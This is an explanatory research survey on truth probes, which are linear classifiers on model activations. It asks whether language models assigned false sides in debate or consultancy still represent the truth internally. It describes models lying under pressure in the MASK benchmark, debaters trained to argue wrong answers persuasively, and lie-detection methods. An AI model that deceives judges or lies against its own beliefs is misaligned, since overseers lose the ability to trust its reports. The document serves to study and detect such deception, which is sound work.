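# Internal truth representations in language models that argue false assigned positions

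## Assigned sides, truth probes and the question they raise

A large language model can argue for an answer it would not give if asked directly. For example, a capable model asked whether Rome or New York City is farther north correctly answers Rome, which is at about 42 degrees north, while New York is a little under 41. A researcher then opens a second conversation, tells the same model to defend New York, and shows its arguments to a judge who has no map. The model may write that New York has colder winters and much more snow, which is true but pushes the judge towards the wrong answer.

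In this example, New York is the model's assigned position, the side it is instructed to defend regardless of what it would otherwise answer. Rome is its private answer, the one it gives when asked outside the role, in a separate call that the other participants do not see. Researchers would like to know whether the model's internal activity still marks New York as the wrong answer while the model argues for it. Truth probes, small classifiers that read this activity, are one way to find out.

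### Debate and consultancy

The practice of assigning sides comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, training agents to win also trains them towards the truth.

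In the game Irving and colleagues designed, each agent chooses what to argue, and both may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. For their experiments, though, they made one player honest and the other a liar so they could test whether honesty beats lying. They also suggested assigning sides at random to human players, since both might otherwise be inclined to tell the truth.

Later work with language models continued to assign sides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend a different one, so one debater always argued for a false answer. Both wrote their arguments at the same time for three rounds, and the judge then read the transcript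 and chose an answer.

Both debaters got the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. Models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, even when explicitly told not to. Khan and colleagues found that it helped to insert a message in the model's own voice confirming which answer it would defend. This matters for probing such a model because the prompt contains the false answer, labelled as the model's own.

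In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The even split gives both answers the same odds at the outset, as in a debate. It also makes consultancy a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. When raters cannot tell true from false, that training rewards answers that merely sound true. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in an exchange structured like a consultancy.

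Assigned sides matter more when models are trained to argue them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters that had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. In the other half, training favoured persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

Not every debate protocol assigns both sides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares assigned debate with *open debate*, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must defend the opposite one, so one of them still argues for the false answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, go further to avoid what they call "forced false advocacy". In their protocol, a proposer defends its own solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues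 (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also assign no sides, but their critic earns 1 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of the judge's votes that go to the solution. A critic facing a correct solution therefore earns more by getting the judge to reject it, which can reward false argument even without an assigned side.

### What a truth probe reads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as a sum:

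*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention output + MLP output

Here *h* is the running list for a token, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms the information already at that token. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer adds can remain available to much later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

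Most truth probes take the list *x* from one layer at one token and compute a single number from it:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant *b*. For example, with three activations *x* = (1.5, −0.4, 2.0), weights *w* = (0.8, 1.0, −0.1) and *b* = −0.2, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. A positive score leans towards "true" and a negative one towards "false". The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, called the truth direction, and the score rises as *x* moves along it. To find *w* and *b*, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model, record the activations and fit *w* and *b* to the labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to decoding brain scans. There are several ways to fit *w* and *b*, and the choice matters.

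The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and three false ones 0.8, −0.5 and −1.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement (the exception is 0.3 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

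An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking runs backwards. Flipping the sign of every score in the example would change the AUROC to 1/9. Jayabahu (2026) stresses in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a backwards probe still carries information, because flipping its scores recovers the ranking, and that a perfect 1.0 describes only the examples tested. AUROC also doesn't depend on the cut-off. Adding 5 to every score would leave it at 0.89, but a probe that calls everything above zero true would then call all six statements true and get half of them wrong.

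### Readable, used and honestly reported

A high AUROC shows that truth can be read from the activations. It takes separate evidence to show that the model uses this information, and further evidence to show that a model arguing the other way is lying, though people easily infer each claim from the one before.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) distinguish what a model "knows" from what it "expresses". A model knows something to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the model's activations, and expresses it to the degree that one could predict it from the model's answer. If a debater is randomly assigned an answer and always endorses it, its endorsement predicts the truth no better than a coin toss, but its activations may still predict the truth very well.

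This is a limited sense of "know". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If the false sentences in a test sounded odd, a probe that responds to how ordinary a sentence sounds would look like a truth probe.

Whether the model uses the information is a question about cause. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that models pick up properties incidentally, including ones their task does not need. To test for use, a researcher has to interfere. In amnesic probing, one deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

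*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and lets the model carry on from *x*′. If its direct answers about Rome and New York then get worse, the deleted part was probably doing some work, although imperfect deletion can damage other information as well. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Activation patching goes the other way: one copies the component along the probe's direction from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output follows.

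A model arguing a false assigned position might use its internal representation of the truth to choose its evidence. For example, a model assigned to argue that New York is farther north than Rome might use the fact that Rome is farther north to avoid mentioning latitudes and write about snow instead. The truth would then affect which evidence the model chose, but not which side it argued. Removing the truth representation might make the argument worse without changing its conclusion.

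Honesty depends on what a speaker believes, which neither of these tests measures directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who wrongly believes there was a bribe, so he discounts the linesmen's correct report that a goal was onside and rules it offside. His call is false, but he is being honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to debate. A debater who defends an incorrect answer is lying only if they believe it is incorrect, and the debater assigned the correct answer may not believe it either, so an answer key alone can't show who is lying.

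Even when a model's private answer is known, it is hard to judge whether the model is being dishonest in arguing for a false position it was assigned. Khan and colleagues tell the judge which debater argues for which answer, so the judge is more like a jury listening to defence counsel than someone questioning a witness. Whether a false argument counts as dishonest in that setting depends on what the speaker is supposed to be vouching for, which cannot be determined from the model's activations.

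### Three ways the signal could change

Everything described so far could happen in a model that has only been given an instruction. Training goes further because it changes the model itself. According to Villuri and colleagues, a gap might open between a model's internal states and its answers because the final stage of training rewards the answers people see but doesn't directly supervise the internal states that produce them.

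A toy example can illustrate the possible effects of training a model on thousands of debates with assigned sides. Suppose that before training, the model's activations consist of only two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 scores them +1 and −1. We then examine the activations again after training.

In decoupling, the points stay where they were, so the old probe still separates true statements from false ones, but the model's assertions no longer depend on the points' positions. In erosion, the two groups move together around (0, 0), and no suitable probe can separate them. In a rotation, true statements move to somewhere like (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1). The old probe then scores every statement 0 and its AUROC falls to 0.5, as it would under erosion, but a new probe with *w* = (0, 1) separates the groups perfectly.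 Real changes could combine these cases. A failing old probe is only weak evidence that the model has lost its representation of truth, since Barez and colleagues report that internal directions drift during training generally and that a probe from one saved stage of a model degrades on another. Distinguishing the cases requires several measures together.

The underlying question is whether the model's persona has changed. A persona is the character, with its traits and outlook, that a model's outputs express in a given context. The helpful assistant that answers "Rome" and the advocate that argues for New York could be one character playing a part, or training could have replaced the assistant with a different character. Theories differ on what it would mean for training to do that.

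If the truth signal survives training to argue, the natural reading is that the model is performing, and that training changed its arguments but not its underlying representation of truth. Overseers could also use the signal when they could not trust the text. That would only require the signal to track truth reliably, whether or not the model uses it, while the claim that the model is performing requires more evidence. If the signal had faded or moved, that would suggest a deeper change, and the old probe would no longer be reliable. Both readings infer something about the model's character from the positions of points in its representation space, and the later sections on training and persona test whether that inference holds.

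## Choosing claims the model itself takes to be false

To study a model arguing for a claim it takes to be false, researchers usually start with a dataset that has an answer key. They can't tell from the key which wrong answers the model would reject, because the model may never have learned the fact or may have learned it wrongly.

Statements the model is mistaken about distort the measurement even with a perfect probe. Suppose a probe scores 1 for every statement the model takes to be true and 0 for every statement it takes to be false, and the model is mistaken about a fifth of the true statements and a fifth of the false ones. A random true statement then outscores a random false one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and ties with it another 32%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80. Someone who ran this probe only during debates might conclude that arguing had degraded the model's representation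 of truth, when the whole loss came from the choice of questions.

### Asking before assigning a side

Researchers can identify claims a model takes to be false by questioning it first. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a test set of lies from trivia questions. They used another model to remove questions with an incorrect answer or more than one correct answer, then kept only those that the model being tested answered correctly when given a neutral prompt.

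When a question has only two options, one correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 questions will get about 500 right, and all 500 would stay in the set. Requiring five correct answers in five separate conversations cuts that to about 31. But repetition only filters out guesses that vary between conversations. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will repeat its answer every time, so the researcher also has to swap the options and reword the question. If the question is which of two cities is farther north, a model that tends to pick the more famous city could still pass, and the researcher would need a related question, such as one about the cities' latitudes, to detect this.

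Output probabilities give a finer measure than counting answers. If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.60 and "New York" 0.20, "Rome" has 0.75 of their combined probability, which a researcher might consider too low to count as knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a statement as neither true nor false for a model when both the statement and its negation fall short of their probability thresholds.

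Researchers can also ask the model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 different questions about the same uncertain case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for capable models and much less well for weak ones. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

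Discarding every item the model gets wrong skews the remaining set towards facts that the model states readily, and a probe that works on those may do worse on facts the model knows less firmly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that in three models, scores computed from internal activity ranked answers better than any measure based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. It still makes sense to drop these items, because the researcher can't show what the model believes about them.

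The assignment itself may change what the model takes to be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. An instruction to argue for New York looks more like the "pretend" prompt, but a prompt that presents New York as the right answer is harder to classify. The model's private answers can also shift during a discussion, so a neutral answer given beforehand only establishes the model's starting position.

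Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. One way to find a belief that a model denies is to test whether the belief affects its answers in another task. They trained a model to treat the user as female while denying that it knew the user's gender. Asked to translate a first-person sentence into French, it wrote "allée", the feminine form. Most models trained to deceive lack such evidence. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found little sign that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some may only have learned to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs, and training models to argue assigned sides could have the same result.

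### Belief and pressure in MASK

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used this kind of questioning in a large test of honesty. Each of the 1,500 examples is about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt makes the truth inconvenient for the model, usually without telling it to lie. For most examples, the researchers also ask about the proposition three times under a neutral prompt, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A second language model converts each reply into a definite value.

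This gives three things to compare: the model's statement under pressure *S*, its belief *B* and the truth *T*. The model lied if *S* differs from *B*, and its belief was inaccurate if *B* differs from *T*. Suppose the true figure is 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes 5% in a press release has lied, even though its belief is accurate. If it gives 5% both times, its belief is inaccurate but it hasn't lied.

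When the neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie, so a low lie rate does not necessarily mean that a model is honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of any model tested, 13.1%, but was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases. In the rest, it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief to contradict. Among the prominent models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60).

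The automatic pipeline's labels are good but imperfect. They agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on 150 hand-labelled examples. Smith and colleagues also doubt that some of the scenarios involve real deceit. In one, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its ramrod-straight posture, as if writing fiction.

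For research on assigned positions, the useful part of MASK is the part that measures what a model believes. MASK's lie rate is informative about the model because the model remains free to tell the truth under pressure. A debater's lie rate would be less informative, because its instructions already fix which side it will defend.

### Debaters with measured beliefs

In 2025, Carro and colleagues applied belief measurement to debate. They started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but including 50 on contested topics such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, took the most common answer as the model's stance, and then reworded the question. If any model's stance changed, they dropped the question, which left 145.

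They also measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of runs that gave each answer. *H* is 0 when all runs agree and about 1.10 when three possible answers are equally common. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.02. GPT-4o's least consistent question scored 0.45, the value when one run in six gives a different answer.

The models then debated each other in two formats, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In sequential debates, one model chose a side and argued first, and its opponent read that argument before arguing the other side. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than the 145 or so of 290 debates expected if order made no difference. Replying second was therefore a large advantage, which makes the simultaneous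 format the better guide to persuasiveness.

Carro and colleagues rated persuasiveness with Elo scores, the system used for chess players, in which the chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 scored +110.7 and Gemini −88.3, a gap that implies o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its prior belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models scored higher when arguing for their prior beliefs, and the consultancy results showed the same tendency.

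Yet when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to find the one that contradicted the model's own belief clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). GPT-5-chat did not know the model's stance. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they aren't sure this applies to models.

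The win rates may instead reflect the judge's own views. In simultaneous debates, Haiku picked the same stance on a given question in 84.5% of its judgments, almost regardless of which model argued which side. Many of the questions were also fairly easy, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. If Haiku shared the debaters' view, the side they believed would have had an advantage however well they argued it. So the study shows that models win more often when they argue for what they believe, but not that believing a claim makes a model better at arguing for it.

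The study also shows why a debater's choice of side is a poor measure of its belief. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model, the model often switched to the judge's presumed view.

A follow-up study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), uses factual claims and measures the judges' prior beliefs instead of the debaters'. It also requires each debater to keep to reasoning that fits its assigned side. This is a useful precaution because two models trained to be truthful may otherwise drift towards saying the same thing in different words, so that the one assigned the false claim never really asserts it.

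### What may count as a belief

Consistent answers are evidence about a model's behaviour, so using a truth probe to make claims about its internal representations requires a separate standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

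Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. This criterion is the easiest to test and the easiest to satisfy by accident. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

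Coherence means that the representation is consistent across logically related claims and paraphrases. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false. We can check this without knowing the right answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't be confident of both. But other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are roughly coherent too, so coherence alone doesn't show that the representation tracks truth.

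Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, so that a direction found with sentences about cities also separates true from false sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want this partly because a probe is most useful where the researcher doesn't already know the answer.

A model uses the representation if the representation affects what the model writes. For example, if a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might then recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

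Asking the model neutral questions repeatedly and in different wordings tests whether its answers are accurate and coherent. It does not establish whether any single direction in the activations is uniform across domains or used by the model.

### When answers and probes disagree

Even without an assigned side, a model's answer and a probe's reading sometimes differ. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Is Sting a police officer?" while a probe on its activations favours no. It is tempting to call this a lie, but they distinguish three patterns:

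- **Confabulation:** the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. Nothing here suggests that the model had the right answer.
- **Deception:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. This is the only pattern that resembles lying, and Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because it doesn't establish intent.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

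Liu and colleagues compared probes with direct answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now old and small models, on three sets of questions. Probes were more accurate on all three, mostly because they were better at signalling uncertainty. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each had information the other lacked. The deception pattern was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe also made many confident errors. GPT-J's direct answers there were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the results.

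A debate experiment should run the probe on the neutral answers first. If the probe's output already differs from the model's answer about Rome and New York before anyone assigns a side, a difference during the debate can't be attributed to the assignment.

### Sorting four claims

Suppose a researcher asks a model about four claims, 20 times each, in varied wording and with no side assigned, and gets these invented results:

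| Claim | Answers of "true" | Category | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City is farther north than Rome | 0 of 20 | Known false | Main test |
| Rome is farther north than New York City | 20 of 20 | Known true | Comparison |
| The Milky Way has an even number of stars | 11 of 20 | Unknown | Check on the probe |
| Humans have free will | 18 of 20 | Contested | Leave out |

Only the New York claim provides a direct test of whether a model still represents a claim as false while defending it, because the answer key marks it false and the model also marks it false every time.

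The Rome claim, which the model takes to be true, is needed for comparison. If the model defended only false claims, a low probe score could result from the model taking the claim to be false or just from its arguing a case. When it defends the Rome claim as well, it is arguing in both conditions, so arguing alone can't explain a difference in scores.

The model has no belief about whether the number of stars is even or odd, so it isn't lying when it defends either answer. Defending these answers can still reveal a bad probe. If the probe's score rises whenever the model defends "even" and falls whenever it defends "odd", the probe is detecting which answer the model was assigned.

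A claim about free will is a poor test for a truth probe because there is no agreed answer to check the probe against. Eighteen matching answers out of 20 look like a belief, and the model may well have a stance. Carro and colleagues' method could test how the model argues against that stance. But if a probe scored the claim low, nobody could tell whether it had detected falsehood, controversy or the model's doubts.

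A real dataset will also contain some claims that the answer key marks false but the model consistently labels true. These don't belong in the main test, since a model defending one is arguing for a claim it takes to be true. They are worth keeping in a separate group to test whether a probe follows the model's view, in which case it should score them high, or the facts, in which case it should score them low.

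## Finding a direction that separates true from false statements

Once a researcher has a set of claims that the model consistently accepts or rejects, they can fit the weights *w* and constant *b* of a truth probe. A good fit is little evidence that the probe tracks truth, because a mid-sized model's residual stream has about 4,000 numbers per token. With 1,000 sentences, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. The researcher therefore needs to test the probe on sentences unlike the ones used to fit it.

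### Fitting a probe step by step

The first step is to write labelled statements from a fixed template, half of them true, so that the true and false statements differ in little except truth. Many later studies reuse the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). One dataset fills "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching and mismatched pairs. Others cover the meanings of Spanish words, which of two numbers is larger, negated versions of the city and translation sentences, and pairs of city claims joined by "and" or "or".

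The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one token. A token's activations can only reflect the text up to that point, so researchers usually choose the last token. Marks and Tegmark use the full stop. At the last word, the statements sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all those ending in "China" were together whether they were true or false.

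The next choice is which layer to probe. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching on LLaMA-2-13B. They asked the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and swapped in activations from the same sentence about Toronto, one token and layer at a time. Swaps at the end of the sentence moved the answer towards TRUE up to about layer 15, where they placed their probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs less computation. For each layer, they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, then chose the layer with the highest ratio.

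After fitting a probe, the researcher tests it on topics not used in the fitting. Holding back a random 20% of the city sentences is a weaker test, because a probe could pass it by detecting whether a city and a country match. A probe for truth should also rank true sentences above false ones when they are about Spanish words or numbers. If the researcher uses those topics to pick the best layer, they are no longer held out, and the final test needs other topics.

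Bao and colleagues also checked that the signal comes from the model rather than the probe. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to sentences about animals. On held-out sentences, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

### Three ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability:

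*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

It then chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the total loss over the labelled statements, where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

loss = −Σ [*y* ln *P* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *P*)]

A true statement adds 0.11 to the loss if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Researchers usually also penalise large weights, since there are more weights than sentences.

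The difference of class means needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

*w* = μ(true) − μ(false)

These two methods can find different directions. Suppose truth moves the activations by ±(1, 0), and an unrelated feature, such as the fame of the city, moves them by ±(2, 2). The true statements then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the activations, but it ranks only three of the four true–false pairs correctly. Logistic regression finds a direction like (1, −1), which ignores fame and ranks all four correctly. This direction classifies the statements better but is a worse guide to how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark use a similar example to argue for the difference of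 means. When the test data resemble the training data, they multiply it by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which corrects for features like fame.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It takes pairs made of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ and looks for a probe whose probabilities behave as they should for opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the loss for one pair as

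(1 − *P*(*x*⁺) − *P*(*x*⁻))² + min(*P*(*x*⁺), *P*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

A probe can also minimise this loss without tracking truth. If it gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it, the loss is only 0.0001. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the affirmative and negated sentences separately, so that the two groups had the same average. Levinstein and Herrmann followed the same procedure with LLaMA 30B, on simple facts and their negations, and the probes still relied on negation. Near the end of the network, one probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, with a loss of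 0.003 and an accuracy of 57%. An answer key is available for assigned positions, so there is little reason to accept this risk there.

### Moving activations along the direction

Besides measuring accuracy, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe's direction affects how the model labels a statement. They showed the model two labelled examples, then a new statement about a Spanish word, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the labels TRUE and FALSE. Then they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled to move the average false statement to the average true one.

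They measured the effect as a share of the natural gap between true and false statements. With *D* for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE),

effect = (*D*(false, shifted) − *D*(false)) / (*D*(true) − *D*(false))

For example, if *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises *D* for false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

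In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted only on sentences about cities and their negations, the difference of means had an effect of 0.85 when making false statements look true and 0.97 when making true statements look false. Logistic regression had effects of 0.33 and 0.52, though both probes classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were 0.81 and 0.95 for the difference of means and 0.61 and 1.00 for logistic regression.

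This remains the best-known evidence that models use a truth direction, but it comes from a narrow task, in which the prompt asks the model to judge whether a short sentence written by someone else is true. Marks and Tegmark tested one family of models on simple, uncontroversial facts, and later researchers have found limits in each respect.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Three probes that Levinstein and Herrmann fitted only on affirmative sentences correctly classified 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing.

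Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. Leaving out noise, they write the activation for a statement as

*x* = μ + τ *t*_G + τ *p* *t*_P

Here μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth shifts the activation the same way along *t*_G whether the statement is affirmative or negated, but negation reverses the shift along *t*_P. The shift along *t*_P depends on the product τ*p*, which is +1 whenever the claim would be true without the "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get +1.

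Suppose μ is zero, *t*_G = (1, 0) and *t*_P = (0, 2). The difference of means is proportional to (1, 2) for a probe fitted only on affirmative sentences, and to (1, 0) for one fitted on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences.

| Sentence | τ | *p* | Activation | Score, affirmative only | Score, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
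| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe is perfect on the first two sentences and exactly backwards on the last two. In general, its direction is *t*_G + *t*_P, while truth moves negated sentences along *t*_G − *t*_P. The gap between its scores for true and false negated sentences is therefore

2(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = 2(‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖²)

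On negated sentences, the probe reverses if *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, performs at chance if they are equally long, and works if *t*_G is longer. Balanced training data solve the problem because the *t*_P terms cancel. A few negated sentences are not enough. If 90% of the training sentences are affirmative, the direction is *t*_G + 0.8 *t*_P, which still reverses in this example. This may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reached only 53% to 60% accuracy on negated facts when trained on about 16,000 affirmative sentences and 550 negated ones about companies. Their probes were small neural networks, though, so the linear formula is only a rough guide.

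Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), on this idea. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes how TTPD centres the activations, finds a truth direction by least squares from balanced data, and finds a second direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. A final classifier uses the scores along both directions, so it can apply a different cut-off to negated sentences. In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reports that TTPD reached 95% accuracy on scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produced lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The summary lists longer contexts as an open problem.

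### The reversal depends on layer and model

The length of *t*_P relative to *t*_G depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted on affirmative city sentences were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated city sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

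The same researchers measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for *t*_P and 0.1 for *t*_G. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, both were about 0.33, and in deeper layers *t*_G had the larger share. If these shares are used in place of the squared lengths in the formula, the crossover falls at about layer 12, which fits the observed recovery. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city sentences and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

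Probes also tend to generalize better in stronger models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated sentences. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than the probing methods. But their standard for success was lenient, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

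Fine-tuning also affects how well a probe fitted on affirmative sentences works on negated ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with geography sentences in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. He started with the base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The sensitivity scores he reports for negated sentences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16, so both probes tended to score false sentences above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, probes fitted in the same way had AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98 on the negated sentences. Probes fitted directly on negated sentences were perfect in both base models, so the information was already present before fine-tuning, but along a direction that the affirmative sentences did not reveal.

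### How far one direction carries

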